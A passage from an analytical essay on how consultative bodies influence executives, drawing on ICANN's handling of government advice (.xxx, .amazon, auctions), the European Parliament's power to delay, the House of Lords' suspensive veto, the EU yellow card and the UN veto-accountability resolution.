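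The 60 per cent threshold sometimes adds nothing to an ordinary majority. With ten directors present, for example, both require six votes. For policies that substantially affect the internet or third parties, the Bylaws already require a majority of all directors, which is nine votes however many attend. On a plain reading, the 60 per cent threshold then requires an extra vote only when every director attends, since with 14 or 15 present it also comes to nine. The threshold matters more for individual decisions, such as whether to sign a contract with one company.

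Even there, it can change the result only if the Board is almost evenly split, though a chair who is unsure of a tenth vote may soften a plan to win that vote.

### .xxx: governments overruled

In March 2011 the Board approved .xxx, a domain for adult entertainment, after the GAC conveyed strong opposition from some of its members. *How ICANN overruled governments on .xxx* (Murphy, 2011) describes this as the first time ICANN had explicitly overruled governments. The vote was close enough to illustrate how today's threshold might work.

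The applicant, ICM Registry, had sought a "sponsored" domain, a type that required broad support from the community it would serve. The Board rejected the application in 2007. ICM took the matter to a review panel, which found that the Board had already accepted in 2005 that ICM met the sponsorship test. By December 2010 the Board intended to sign a contract with ICM. ICANN's *Approval of ICM Registry Application for .XXX* (2011) records that ICANN accepted an assessment that signing would conflict with three items of GAC advice, and so opened the consultation its Bylaws required.

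The GAC reported in its final advice that some members neither endorsed nor opposed .xxx, while others were "emphatically opposed". GAC (2011) warned that some governments might block the domain, and passed on experts' concern that blocking could threaten the stability of the domain name system. The committee was also dissatisfied with the Board's answers on whether ICM had met the sponsorship test. Murphy describes the last round of the consultation as a terse ten-minute meeting. The Board then approved the contract, and ICANN (2011) published a long rationale explaining how the decision fitted the GAC's advice or why it departed from it.

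The directors' explanations show how the advice influenced them. In ICANN's *Transcript of Director Voting Statements for Resolutions 2011.03.18.23* (2011), Katim Touray gave the damage to ICANN's relations with governments as his only reason for voting no. He said many governments would be happy to see ICANN gone and were pressing to move its work to other international bodies. George Sadowsky also voted no. He doubted that ICM had real community support, and he feared that governments would filter the domain and that the single worldwide system of names would start to break up.

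Bertrand de la Chapelle shared many of these concerns but voted yes. He argued that a refusal would settle nothing, because it would lead to lawsuits and somebody would apply for .xxx again under the coming rules for new domains. Those rules would not oblige the operator to accept the restrictions that ICM had accepted. Touray's vote is fairly direct evidence that governments' advice can sway a director who expresses no view on the merits. But he was responding to the governments' ability to take ICANN's work elsewhere, which a committee of experts giving the same advice under the same rules would not have had.

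Reports of the vote count differ slightly. eWeek's *ICANN Approves .XXX Domain for Adult Web Content* (2011) gives nine votes for, three against and four abstentions, as does BTW Media's *GAC advice and the governmental veto that is not called one*, which cites the Board's minutes. Internet Commerce Association's *ICANN Board Locks Down New gTLD Timeline, Approves .XXX Contract* gives four against and three abstentions. In both counts, nine of sixteen directors (56 per cent) voted yes, one fewer than a 60 per cent rule would have required.

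But the result would have depended on how many directors were present. eWeek reports that two of the directors who abstained cited possible conflicts of interest. If one of them had left before the vote, the nine votes in favour would have been exactly 60 per cent of the fifteen remaining directors, and the contract would have gone through. An institution that adopts a threshold like this should therefore say whether a director with a conflict counts towards the total.

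The threshold would probably not have applied to .xxx anyway, because it applies only to advice that no GAC member formally opposed, and the GAC had reported that its members disagreed. Under the present Bylaws, the Board would still have had to give governments notice and reasons, but the 2016 bargain removed the duty to negotiate with them in disputes of this kind, as the Board had to do in 2011.

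### .amazon: the cost of deferring completely

In the .amazon case the Board made the opposite mistake. In April 2012 Amazon applied for .amazon and its equivalents in Chinese and Japanese characters. That November Brazil and Peru filed an "early warning", a notice of concern that falls short of an objection. They argued that a private company's control of the name would prevent its use to protect the Amazon region and for websites about its people. They also noted that the name matched part of the English title of the region's treaty organisation, and that the region's governments had not given their support.

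ICANN's evaluators gave the .amazon application full marks in July 2013 and found that the name was not on the list of geographic names that need government approval. Three days later the GAC discussed it in Durban. Brazil and Peru led the opposition, and about 18 delegates supported them, almost all without giving reasons of their own. Peru's representative said, wrongly, that the name was on the protected list, and nobody corrected this during the meeting. The GAC's chair had turned down Amazon's request to circulate its own material. She asked whether anyone opposed a consensus objection, saw no one who did, and declared the matter decided. The GAC then advised the Board that the applications should not proceed, and gave no reasons.

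Under ICANN's guidebook for applicants, consensus advice of this kind created a "strong presumption" against approval. A committee acting for the Board commissioned an opinion from a French law professor, Jerome Passa, who concluded that neither Brazil nor Peru had a legal right to the name. The committee also had the findings of an independent expert from a separate objection procedure, who had seen no material harm to the region and suggested that ".amazonia" would serve its people just as well. In May 2014 the committee still refused the applications. It cited the presumption and two of the points in the early warning, without explaining why they were good reasons.

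Amazon sought independent review and won in 2017. The panel (Bonner, O'Brien and Matz, *Final Declaration*) found that the GAC did not have to give reasons for its advice, but that the Board had to give reasons for its decision and could not simply point to the advice. By deferring completely, the Board had treated a strong presumption as conclusive. It had failed in its duty to judge for itself whether there was a sound public-policy reason, and the panel could find none in the documents the Board had relied on. The panel also criticised the GAC for denying Amazon the chance to submit a written statement, but rejected Amazon's claim of discrimination. Matz dissented in part.

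The hearing produced unusually good evidence of the GAC's influence. Akram Atallah, a senior ICANN executive who had attended every meeting at which the committee discussed the applications, testified that they would have gone ahead if the GAC had not advised against them. He said consensus advice set a bar "too high for the Board to say no". He also said the committee had never questioned .ipiranga, a domain named after a famous Brazilian waterway, because neither Brazil nor the GAC had opposed it.

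In 2014 the Board deferred to governments because of the guidebook's presumption and because it believed it lacked the expertise to second-guess them about the public interest. No 60 per cent rule applied at the time. This suggests that a small executive may give way to a united consultative body before any voting rule forces it to.

According to BTW Media's account of ICANN's resolutions, the panel recommended that the Board promptly reconsider Amazon's applications for the domain on their merits. In October 2017 the Board asked the GAC for more information about its reasons, and talks with the company and the governments of the region followed. In May 2019 the Board accepted commitments that Amazon had offered and let the applications proceed, although some governments were still unhappy. The governments had delayed the domain for years but did not get the refusal they wanted.

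The case has made poorly explained advice riskier. The present Bylaws require advisory committees to explain their advice, so the GAC could not now give advice without reasons, as it did in Durban. The working group behind the 2016 reforms added that the Board should judge whether the explanation is good enough. This is reasonable, since the Board must give reasons for its own decisions and needs the committees' reasons to do so. But the review procedure, like judicial review in the United States, helped a party with the means to fight a long case, at the expense of governments that had won the argument inside the GAC.

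### Auctions: a refusal that changed the plan

The dispute over auctions is the best test of the present rules, because it took place entirely under them. When several applicants want the same new domain and none gives way, ICANN auctions it as a last resort. An ordinary charity has little chance of outbidding a large company. In June 2023 the GAC advised the Board to avoid auctions between commercial and non-commercial applicants, and suggested exploring alternatives such as drawing lots.

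BTW Media's chronology, which draws on the Board's resolutions and published replies, shows each step of the Bylaws' procedure in use. The Board delayed its answer while it considered related policy recommendations. In June 2024 it formally declared that its plans might be inconsistent with the advice, and opened the consultation. It argued that ICANN would struggle to sort applicants by their business plans, that drawing lots might face legal restrictions, and that policy recommendations it had already adopted kept auctions as the last resort.

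Its last argument shows that governments have weaker protection than the bodies that make policy on domain names when the two conflict. The Board needs two-thirds of its votes, or 11 of 16, to reject a recommendation from those bodies, but only 10 to reject advice from the GAC. A threshold therefore has to be judged against the other thresholds in the same institution.

The GAC replied by calling for an urgent discussion across ICANN's whole community, which led to a narrower proposal. Applicants could name a replacement in advance and switch to it if somebody else wanted their first choice. Auctions would still settle any remaining conflicts. The Board and the GAC agreed that this was a mutually acceptable solution. In January 2025, 19 months after the GAC had first raised the matter, the Board rejected the original advice and adopted the compromise instead.

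The rules for applicants changed between the Board's declaration and its final decision, although the outcome would be a defeat for the governments in a simple count of accepted advice. The change isn't conclusive evidence of influence, because the Board might have decided to allow replacement names on its own. The governments' gain was also modest. A charity can now avoid an auction by accepting its second-choice name, but if it insists on its first choice, it can still lose that name to the highest bidder.

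Compulsory negotiation probably influenced the Board more in this case than the voting threshold did. The Board later rejected the GAC's advice as written, so it evidently had the votes. But it could not settle the matter just by explaining why drawing lots was a bad idea. It had to look for a solution that the governments would accept, and the advice was specific enough for both sides to tell whether they had found one.

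### How much advice does the Board accept?

In 2015 the GAC asked its independent secretariat to review how the Board had treated the committee's advice from the June 2012 Prague meeting to the early 2015 Singapore meeting. For each piece of advice, the secretariat assessed whether the Board had accepted it, how far ICANN had carried it out, and whether the result met the governments' original intention.

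The main finding of GAC (2016), a letter to the Board's chair, was that nobody could always tell what had become of the GAC's advice. The letter reported difficulty at all three stages and gave no overall acceptance rate. Three years of formal communication between the GAC and the Board had left no reliable record of what it achieved. The GAC called this a problem of transparency and accountability for itself as well as for ICANN. Vague advice is hard to track, and governments had not always followed up on the advice they gave.

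The review found that the Board was less likely to accept and carry out advice exactly as given when that advice sought to impose restrictions, safeguards or checks on others. Advice had a better chance when it was less contentious and affected other parties less. This fits the pattern at the NTSB and the IMF, where undemanding recommendations also did best.

Governments' advice carried the least weight where it would have burdened others the most, but this pattern doesn't show that the Board was ignoring governments. The Board must also weigh objections from the companies that would bear a new restriction, which take part in ICANN too, often through the bodies that make its policy. These companies will resist advice to impose identity checks on buyers of domain names, but not advice to publish a report.

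Record-keeping has improved since then. In ICANN's *Board-GAC Recommendation Implementation WG Presentation to the GAC Plenary* (2017), Markus Kummer, speaking for the Board's side, told governments that a new system allowed timely replies. ICANN keeps a public register that tracks each item of advice from the Board's response to its later status. But BTW Media points out that the status labels can mislead. The Board can accept advice in principle while making action depend on feasibility or further policy work, and an item may close because the Board has replied, even if governments didn't get what they asked for. The IMF's auditors found the same problem with actions that managers completed by writing a paper.

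A better register would record the Board's response to advice separately from the outcome. For each item of consensus advice, it could show what the GAC asked for, what the Board first planned, how the directors voted, and what ICANN eventually did. It could then list the auctions case as advice that the Board rejected but that still changed the plan. The Board must already note when advice was a material factor, so collecting those notes in one place would supply part of this record.

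### A disguised veto, or a veto for one objector?

Critics of the GAC's special status fear that it gives governments an effective veto. The Board can reject their advice, but only with a larger majority than usual, and it must explain its reasons, negotiate with the governments, and then explain its final decision. The governments also keep their power to legislate. Directors who expect all this may drop a proposal early. The best evidence for this view is Atallah's testimony, which described a Board that felt unable to refuse. Touray's worry about ICANN's survival also supports it.

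In practice, governments can delay a Board decision and extract concessions, but "veto" is too strong a word for this power. The Board approved .xxx, eventually let .amazon proceed, and kept its auctions. The .amazon panel also told the Board that it must not simply obey GAC advice. Atallah told the same panel that this advice had affected fewer than 20 of more than 1,900 applications for new domains. The number may be low because of anticipatory adjustment, with applicants avoiding names that governments might oppose, but Amazon and ICM at least were not deterred.

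The opposite complaint is that the rules make it too easy to silence governments, because any government, however weak, can remove the protection given to advice by formally objecting, even if it persuades no one else. If 150 governments agree and one objects, the Board can reject the advice by an ordinary majority and need not negotiate. It still has to consider the advice and give reasons, so the 150 governments are in roughly the same position as the NTSB.

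The late 2015 draft of the reform discussed the risk that one government might abuse its right to object, and noted that the GAC could change its own procedures in response. Annex 11 gives an example: the GAC could refuse to let a country maintain an objection on the same issue if no other country joins it. This would help against a government acting alone but would do little against a major power, which can usually find one ally.

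The need for consensus also limits what governments can do in ICANN's other procedures. Digital Watch's *GAC sessions on the implementation of new bylaws* reports that in 2017 members were considering a rule that the GAC would not use its powers in the Empowered Community when it could not reach a consensus. When the community approved changes to the Bylaws in July 2026, the Empowered Community Administration's certification listed the other four groups as approving, but not the GAC.

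The consensus rule in one respect makes advice easier to produce, because it requires only that no government objects, and a government that says nothing counts as part of the consensus. In Durban a couple of determined governments with about 18 supporters could commit the whole committee because the rest stayed quiet. Silence therefore helps the governments that propose something, whereas at the IMF it favours management. This can help small states with a strong interest in one issue, as long as no larger state cares enough to object.

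Both complaints are partly right, but about different kinds of issue. When one group of governments cares deeply and the others are indifferent, the GAC can reach consensus advice, and the Board will hesitate to refuse it. On issues that divide the major powers, the GAC's strongest rights are unlikely to apply. The two-tier proposal from Denmark and its European partners would have handled these divisive issues better than the rule ICANN adopted. It kept the high threshold for advice without objections and would also have obliged the Board to negotiate over advice that only a handful of governments opposed.

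## When does a power to delay become a power to change the decision?

ICANN's dispute over auctions lasted 19 months, partly because the Board had to negotiate with governments before it could refuse their advice. Some consultative bodies can affect the timetable more directly through a suspensive veto, which lets them delay a decision or force a second one but not block it permanently. This power changes decisions only when waiting is worse for the executive than giving way.

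A simple calculation shows when that happens. Suppose a decision is worth V to the executive, and the consultative body offers to end the delay in return for an amendment that costs the executive A. If the executive accepts, it gets V − A at once. If it refuses, it waits T months at a cost of c a month, and it runs a risk p of losing the decision altogether in the meantime, for instance because an election removes its majority. Refusing is then worth V − pV − cT. The executive does better by conceding when

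A < cT + pV

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the executive loses 2 for each month of delay, the delay lasts 12 months, and there is a 10 per cent risk of losing a decision worth 50. The right-hand side is then 24 + 5 = 29, so the executive should accept an amendment that would make it lose 10, or even 25. If the delay lasts only two months and the risk falls to 2 per cent, the total is 4 + 1 = 5, and the executive should refuse both amendments. But a short delay can be as powerful as a long one when the matter is urgent. If the executive lost 14 in each of those two months, the total would again be 29.

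The total is the most the executive should concede, and it may be able to concede less. Before it concedes anything, it has to believe that the consultative body will use the delay, and will lift it in return for the amendment. T counts only the extra waiting, so T is zero for a six-month delay if the executive needed those six months to prepare anyway.

### The opinion the Council had to wait for

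The European Parliament is a good test because for decades it could do little more than give an opinion on most European laws. Under the consultation procedure, the European Commission proposes a law, Parliament gives its opinion, and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, decides. The treaties set no deadline for the opinion, and until 1980 it was unclear whether the Council could go ahead without Parliament's opinion.

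The case that settled this concerned isoglucose, a sweetener made from cereals. In March 1979 the Commission proposed new rules for the isoglucose market, and in April the Council asked Parliament for an opinion so that the rules could apply from 1 July. Parliament did not debate the proposal until May, when it rejected its agriculture committee's report and sent the matter back to the committee. Europe then held its first direct elections to Parliament, which would not meet again until 17 July. The Council adopted the regulation on 25 June and wrote in the preamble that it had consulted Parliament.

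Roquette Frères, a company subject to the new production quotas, asked the European Court of Justice to annul the regulation. The judgment, which appears in the Jean Monnet Program's *Teaching Material*, held that consultation lets Parliament "play an actual part in the legislative process", so the Council had to obtain Parliament's opinion, not merely ask for it. The Council argued that Parliament's own conduct had made this impossible. The Court did not decide whether that could ever be an excuse, because the Council had not tried everything it could, such as requesting Parliament's emergency procedure or an extraordinary session.

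The ruling did not save Roquette from the quotas. The Council obtained Parliament's opinion, reinstated the quotas retroactively in 1981, and won when producers challenged them again. Parliament gained much more from the ruling in later negotiations, because it could now delay any law that required its opinion.

Parliament rewrote its rules of procedure in 1981 to make use of its power to delay, as the Penguin Companion to EU's *Isoglucose case* explains. It could now vote on its amendments but postpone the final vote, which produced the formal opinion, until the Commission had said whether it accepted them. If the answer was unsatisfactory, Parliament could send the proposal back to committee. The Commission's answer mattered because the Council could change the Commission's text only by unanimity. Once the Commission had written an amendment into its proposal, a single government could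 prevent the others from removing it. Parliament could thus use delay to gain the protection of a high rejection threshold, which its amendments would not otherwise have had.

### When Parliament delayed for the wrong reasons

The Court limited this power in 1995, in Case C-65/93. The Community gave developing countries lower tariffs under a scheme that was due to expire at the end of 1992. In October, the Council asked Parliament for an urgent opinion on extending it. Parliament agreed to treat the matter as urgent, sent the proposal back to committee in November, and put it on the agenda for 18 December, its last sitting day of the year. That day, 14 members asked Parliament to adjourn the sitting, and it did so without debating the proposal.

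Officials of the Council and Parliament spoke by telephone and concluded that an extraordinary session before the new year was impractical. The Council adopted the regulation on 21 December. In January Parliament debated the proposal, passed 17 amendments to a law already in force, and later sued.

This time the Court sided with the Council. It confirmed that the Council normally needs Parliament's opinion, but held that both institutions must cooperate sincerely. Parliament had known about the deadline and had adjourned for reasons unrelated to the tariffs, so it could not complain that the Council had acted without its opinion. According to the Penguin Companion to EU, Parliament afterwards avoided openly refusing to give an opinion and instead said it needed more information, a public hearing or further talks.

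Two other judgments affect how useful a delay is to Parliament. In *Parliament v Council* (1992), the Court held that the Council must consult Parliament again if the final text, taken as a whole, departs substantially from the one Parliament saw. Otherwise the Council could collect an opinion on a harmless draft and then adopt a different law. A 1995 judgment on aid to the former Soviet states helped the Council. Parliament had complained that the consultation was a sham because ministers had all but settled the matter before receiving its opinion. According to *The EU as an Area of Freedom, Security and…Diplomacy* (2026), the Court answered that the Council may use the waiting time to prepare its position as long as it does not finally adopt that position.

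Letting the Council negotiate internally while Parliament deliberates is sensible, since making ministers sit idle would be wasteful. But it also makes waiting easier for the Council, and Parliament's opinion may arrive after the governments have struck a delicate bargain that they will be reluctant to reopen.

Van Nuffel (1995) notes in *Case C-65/93, European Parliament v. Council of the European Union* that once the Court let Parliament sue to defend its own rights, Parliament did so every time it felt they had been harmed. In the earlier isoglucose case, it had needed a company with its own commercial grievance to start the lawsuit. A power to delay is worth much less if the executive can ignore it and nobody with an interest in enforcing it can go to court.

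### What 925 proposals show

Kardasheva (2009), in *The Power to Delay*, studied all 925 consultation proposals that the EU completed between May 1999 and April 2007 to see whether the European Parliament's power to delay changed laws. She concluded that Parliament could substantially influence the results by delaying. Earlier scholars had mostly acknowledged this power but left it out of their models.

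Her doctoral thesis from the same year, *Legislative Package Deals in EU Decision-Making*, sets out the method. For each proposal that Parliament tried to amend, Kardasheva identified the issues it contested and checked whether its demands appeared in the Council's final law. She then tested whether Parliament was more likely to succeed when it delayed its opinion, allowing for other explanations such as the urgency of the proposal and the Commission's position.

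The Council ignored Parliament's demands in more than 80 per cent of the proposals, but delay made success more likely. Kardasheva suggests that delay draws ministers' attention to Parliament's demands and leaves time for informal meetings. It also adds something close to a second reading to a procedure that has only one, because Parliament can reveal its position and see how the Council reacts before issuing its opinion.

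Parliament also did better when the proposal was urgent, as the bargaining condition predicts, and when the Commission supported it. Its success depended too on what it demanded. Kardasheva expected ministers to resist demands that cost their governments money or gave Parliament more power, and to accept demands about fundamental rights more readily.

Parliament also did better when it could link the proposal to another one that it could veto. By this time many EU laws needed the agreement of both Parliament and the Council, under a procedure then called co-decision. Parliament could threaten to hold up one of those laws unless the Council gave way on a law that required only consultation. Some of Parliament's apparent power as a consultative body therefore came from its veto over other laws. A body that is only ever consulted cannot make the same threat, which seriously limits how far the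 lesson applies to other institutions.

A later study, Kirpsza's *Skuteczność poprawek Parlamentu Europejskiego w procedurze konsultacji* (2015), broadly confirms Kardasheva's results. It covers the 599 laws from May 1999 to June 2009 to which Parliament proposed at least one amendment under consultation. Kirpsza left out technical changes and requests that the Council did not dispute, and grouped amendments on the same point into a single demand. The Council accepted 385 of the 1,196 demands, or 32 per cent. This figure can't be compared directly with Kardasheva's, because she counted proposals rather than separate demands.

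Delay also raised the chance of success in Kirpsza's data, as did support from the Commission and the approach of a European election. The election effect applied to the last six months before the vote, when the Council may want to finish its business before Parliament's membership changes. Linking a proposal to another law raised the odds of success by about 125 per cent, which would raise a 30 per cent chance to about 49 per cent. The Council's voting rule made no difference. Financial demands did better than he had expected, while demands for more institutional power did worst.

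Neither study proves that delay caused all of these successes. Parliament chose when to delay, and it presumably did so when it cared most and thought the Council might move. A long wait can also be a sign that negotiations are going well. Kirpsza controls for each law's importance crudely, by counting the introductory paragraphs in its text. But the two studies are consistent with each other, with the bargaining condition and with the judgement in the Penguin Companion to EU that Parliament's leverage was significant only when the Council was short of time. Together they are good evidence that delay can produce influence, though only over a minority of decisions.

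Parliament itself spent decades campaigning to replace consultation with co-decision, and the Lisbon Treaty of 2009 made co-decision the normal way to pass EU laws. According to a fact sheet from the European Parliament (2026), consultation still applies in areas such as taxation, competition and parts of social policy.

### The House of Lords and the bills it never had to delay

In Britain, by contrast, the House of Lords lost its full veto and was left with a power of delay. Until 1911 this unelected chamber could reject any bill that the elected House of Commons had passed. In 1909 it rejected the government's budget, and after two general elections the government pushed through the Parliament Act 1911. Since then the Lords have been able to delay bills that deal only with taxation or spending by just one month. The Act let them delay most other bills for about two years, since the Commons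 had to pass a bill in three successive sessions to override them. The Parliament Act 1949 reduced this to two sessions and about one year.

The Lords kept their full veto over any bill to extend a parliament beyond five years, so a government cannot use the Parliament Acts to postpone an election. The Acts also don't cover bills that start in the Lords or secondary legislation (the detailed rules that ministers make under existing laws).

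Governments have rarely needed to override the Lords, and only seven bills became law this way between 1911 and 2004. The first two, in 1914, gave Ireland home rule and disestablished the Church in Wales, and the third was the 1949 Act itself. The other four allowed the prosecution of war crimes committed in Nazi-held territory (1991), introduced party lists for European elections (1999), equalised the age of consent for gay men (2000) and banned hunting with dogs (2004).

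Irish home rule shows how a decision can be lost during a delay. The government introduced the bill in April 1912, and it became law in September 1914, a few weeks after Britain entered the First World War. Parliament immediately suspended it until the war was over, and it never came into force. Without the House of Lords' two-year delay, Ireland might have had its own parliament before the war began. The peers could not have planned this, but a longer delay leaves more time for events to change the outcome.

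Counting overridden vetoes is as misleading as counting accepted advice, because it includes only the cases in which the threat of delay failed. The government preferred to wait for the seven bills, but when the threat succeeds, it compromises or gives up and never invokes the Acts. In 1949, for instance, the Labour government got its bill to nationalise the steel industry through the Lords by agreeing to put off the takeover until after the next general election, which gave voters a chance to stop it. In 2000 peers rejected a bill that would have let magistrates refuse some defendants a jury trial. Ministers said they would bring it back, but they dropped the plan after an election and a review of the courts.

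In *The Policy Impact of Defeats in the House of Lords*, Russell and Sciara (2008) followed up government defeats in the chamber in the years after 1999 and found that the government had largely accepted about four in ten. Most of those defeats concerned single amendments, and ministers often gave way within weeks. They did so partly because of the threat of a year's delay, but also because some of their own MPs agreed with the peers and because parliamentary time is scarce even when a government is sure to win.

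The delay under the 1949 Act is often much shorter than a year, because the year runs from the bill's second reading in the Commons, the first full debate on it, and much of it passes while the bill is making normal progress. The bill on European elections had its second reading in November 1997. The Lords refused to give way on party lists in November 1998, the Commons passed the bill again, and it became law in January 1999. The peers had delayed the government by about two months, and it still had the new system ready for the elections that June. In the bargaining condition, T was small and p was close to zero, and the government conceded nothing on party lists.

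A consultative body must also be willing to use its power. By convention, the Lords do not reject bills that the governing party promised in its election manifesto, because peers know that elected MPs have a stronger claim to decide. In 1999 the government removed most of the hereditary peers, who had given the Conservatives a built-in advantage. Many of the remaining members felt more entitled to object, although the law on delay had not changed. The effect of this is hard to judge from the number of defeats. The new House defeated Labour governments far more often than the old one had defeated the Conservative governments of 1979 to 1997, but the old House had defeated the Labour governments of 1974 to 1979 at an even higher rate. A body with a broad and credible membership may still be more willing to use the same formal power.

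### Making the executive decide twice

Some rules make the executive reconsider a proposal without imposing a long wait. The best known is the EU's "yellow card". National parliaments have eight weeks to object that a proposed EU law breaches subsidiarity, the principle that the EU should act only where its members cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves. Each parliament has two votes, one per chamber if it has two chambers. If the objections reach a third of all votes, or a quarter for proposals on policing and criminal justice, the Commission must review its proposal. It may then keep, change or withdraw it, and must give reasons.

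Parliaments reached the threshold in 2012, 2013 and 2016.

| Year | Proposal | Votes against | Votes needed | The Commission's decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Rules on the right to strike across borders | 19 of 54 | 18 | Withdrew it | No law |
| 2013 | A European Public Prosecutor's Office | 18 of 56 | 14 | Kept it | Law in 2017, for 20 states |
| 2016 | Equal pay for workers posted abroad | 22 of 56 | 19 | Kept it | Law in 2018 |

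The Commission withdrew one of the three proposals that drew yellow cards, but it denied that this proposal, from 2012, breached subsidiarity. It said it was withdrawing the proposal because it did not expect enough support from the Council and the European Parliament. The law needed every government's agreement, so it would probably have failed anyway, and the yellow card made this obvious sooner.

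The other two cards fit the bargaining condition well. The Commission took about a month to confirm its plan for a public prosecutor and about ten weeks to confirm the one on posted workers. The laws took about four years and two years to pass, respectively, so the reviews added little to the wait. The parliaments also had nothing to offer in return for an amendment, because they had already cast their votes and could not withdraw their objections to speed things up.

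The 2013 yellow card may have had more influence than the Commission's answer suggests. The Commission had proposed a centralised office under a single European prosecutor. The final law put a college in charge, with a prosecutor from each participating country, which was closer to what some of the objecting parliaments had wanted. But national governments made this change in the Council, where they had votes, so the parliaments may have influenced their own governments more than they influenced the Commission.

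ICANN has a similar rule in section 18.6 of its Bylaws. Every few years, a team from ICANN's communities reviews how well ICANN's affiliate maintains the master list of top-level domains. If the team recommends changing the contract for this work, and two of ICANN's policy councils approve the recommendation by large majorities, it goes to the Board. If the Board rejects it, ICANN must hold a community forum to discuss the rejection. The Board must decide again within 45 days of the forum, but it may reach the same decision.

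Section 18.6 is better designed than the yellow card in one respect, because it also applies when the Board fails to decide. If the Board has neither accepted nor rejected the recommendation after 45 days, the forum takes place anyway, so the directors cannot avoid it by leaving the recommendation off the agenda. They must also meet their critics at the forum before the second vote, whereas the Commission can conduct its review in private. There is no well-known case of the Board reversing itself under this rule, so its value is a matter of judgement. Two votes within a few months will usually give the same result unless the forum produces new information or the first vote was close.

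A delay that nobody can lift gives no bargaining power. For example, ICANN must give at least 21 days' public notice before its Board acts on a policy that substantially affects the internet or third parties. The notice period helps people who want to comment, but no committee can offer to shorten it in exchange for an amendment.

### Delay helps whoever likes things as they are

A power to delay can only be used against action. If the consulted states want the executive to do something, such as fund a programme or restrain a powerful member, they gain nothing by being able to slow it down. The European Parliament had this problem for years. In a 1991 article that the Jean Monnet Program reprints, the legal scholar Joseph Weiler observed that Parliament's everyday complaint was that the Council did too little. Governments were vetoing laws that Parliament wanted, and Parliament could not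 get those laws passed by withholding its opinion.

The remedy for inaction is a deadline that somebody can enforce. EU institutions can sue each other for failing to act. In Case 13/83, cited in the European Parliament's fact sheet, the Court ruled against the Council for not taking measures on transport. Section 18.6 partly provides this remedy by treating the Board's silence like a refusal. A body whose members want action as often as restraint would need a rule of this kind as well as a power to delay.

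Delay may also harm outsiders. If the 1992 tariff scheme had lapsed, it would have hurt exporters in developing countries, including Cambodia, Liberia and Zambia, which the new regulation was adding to the list of least developed countries. The Council would have suffered mainly through damaged relations with those countries. If a consultative body is made up of weaker states, a delay could easily hurt its own members more than the executive, which would then have little reason to take the threat seriously.

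An executive in no hurry can ignore a suspensive veto, whatever the rules are. Sometimes waiting suits it, for example when its members disagree and want an excuse to postpone the argument. If c is zero or negative, a longer delay won't help unless it also raises the risk of losing the decision. In such cases the consultative body needs another mechanism, such as a rejection threshold or a reviewer.

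At the other extreme, an executive may claim that it cannot wait at all. An emergency exception reduces T to zero and removes the consultative body's leverage in the cases where delay would have been most powerful. But any executive body that might have to act within days, such as an AI regulator, needs some exception. The difficulty is stopping the executive from declaring emergencies for its own convenience.

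Case C-65/93 shows how hard this is. The tariff scheme's expiry date was known in advance, but the Commission did not make its proposal until mid-October, and the Council sent it to Parliament ten weeks before the deadline. The Court accepted that the matter was urgent, but its Advocate General, who advises the judges before they rule, was not convinced that the Council had proved this. He also thought the Council could not give itself an emergency exception that the treaty did not contain. His concern was reasonable, since an executive that sends its proposals late can create the urgency it then relies on. The judges largely avoided this danger by basing their decision on Parliament's bad conduct rather than giving the Council a general right to act alone whenever time is short.

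Parliament had suggested a better solution in the isoglucose case. It argued that if a measure really could not wait, and the Council had tried everything to get an opinion in time, the Council should be able to take only temporary measures. The Court did not need to rule on this. Under such a rule, the executive could deal with the emergency at once but would still need the opinion before making its decision permanent. The consultative body would lose its influence over only the first few weeks, provided that the temporary measure expired on a fixed date and the executive could not simply renew it.

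## Has making the Security Council answer for its vetoes changed anything?

A consultative body that can neither block nor delay a decision may still be able to make the executive account for it afterwards. The best-known example of such mandatory reporting is at the United Nations, where since 2022 the General Assembly has had to take up the matter whenever one of the Security Council's five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) casts a veto. Unusually, the complaint is mostly about decisions the Council fails to take.

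A veto occurs when a permanent member votes against a draft resolution that has the nine votes it needs from the Council's fifteen members. The Assembly cannot abolish this power. *Living with the Veto* (2026), by Security Council Report, a research group that follows the Council, notes that all five permanent members would have to ratify any change to the UN Charter. They made the veto a condition of founding the organisation. At the San Francisco conference in 1945, the US senator Tom Connally told delegates that they could defeat the veto only by tearing up the Charter, and then tore up his own copy of the draft. States that dislike the veto have therefore looked for ways to discourage its use.

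### Annual reports that explain little

Article 24(3) of the Charter has always required the Council to submit annual reports to the Assembly and, "when necessary", special ones. Article 15 requires the Assembly to consider these reports, which must include an account of the measures the Council has "decided upon or taken". A vetoed draft produces no measure, so the Council can comply with this wording without explaining any veto.

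The annual reports have long been mostly lists of meetings, resolutions and letters. In 1996 the Assembly asked for a more substantive and analytical account, and states have repeated the request in many of their yearly debates on the report. The Council's members have to agree on the text. This is probably much of the reason the reports are bland, because a state that has cast a veto is unlikely to approve a report that questions its reasons. The reports also come late, so a veto cast in January may not come up in the Assembly's yearly debate until the middle of the following year.

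Special reports could have filled the gap, but the Charter lets the Council decide when one is necessary. The Council's rules of procedure require one only when it declines to recommend a state for UN membership or postpones considering the application.

### What resolution 76/262 requires

The Assembly adopted resolution 76/262 without a vote on 26 April 2022. Liechtenstein led the campaign for it with a small group of states, including Mexico. *Introductory Note to G.A. Res. 76/262 on a Standing Mandate*, by Arrocha Olabuenaga, describes the resolution's origins from inside the Mexican mission. Drafting took more than three years, with a long pause during the pandemic. Two Russian vetoes then sped it up, one in December 2021 on a climate and security text that 113 states had co-sponsored, and one in February 2022 on the invasion of Ukraine.

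Under the first clause, the President of the General Assembly "shall convene" a formal meeting within ten working days of any veto to debate the situation that the vetoed draft concerned. The Assembly cannot give the Council orders, but it can bind itself. Because the duty falls on the Assembly's own President, a permanent member cannot prevent the meeting by refusing to cooperate.

The trigger also leaves little to argue about, because nobody needs a reviewer to establish that a permanent member has cast a veto. Article 27(3) of the Charter, an older rule, leaves more room for argument. It requires a Council member that is a party to a dispute to abstain from votes on settling it peacefully. States can disagree about what a "dispute" is, who is a party to it, and which chapter of the Charter a draft falls under, and no reviewer routinely settles these disagreements. Security Council Report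 cites eight cases of compliance between 1946 and 1951, then 16 breaches between 1952 and 1990, and hardly any compliance since 1960.

The only exception to the first clause is that the President need not call a debate if the Assembly is meeting in an emergency special session on the same situation. These sessions have their own rules and often, as the war in Ukraine showed, a different purpose.

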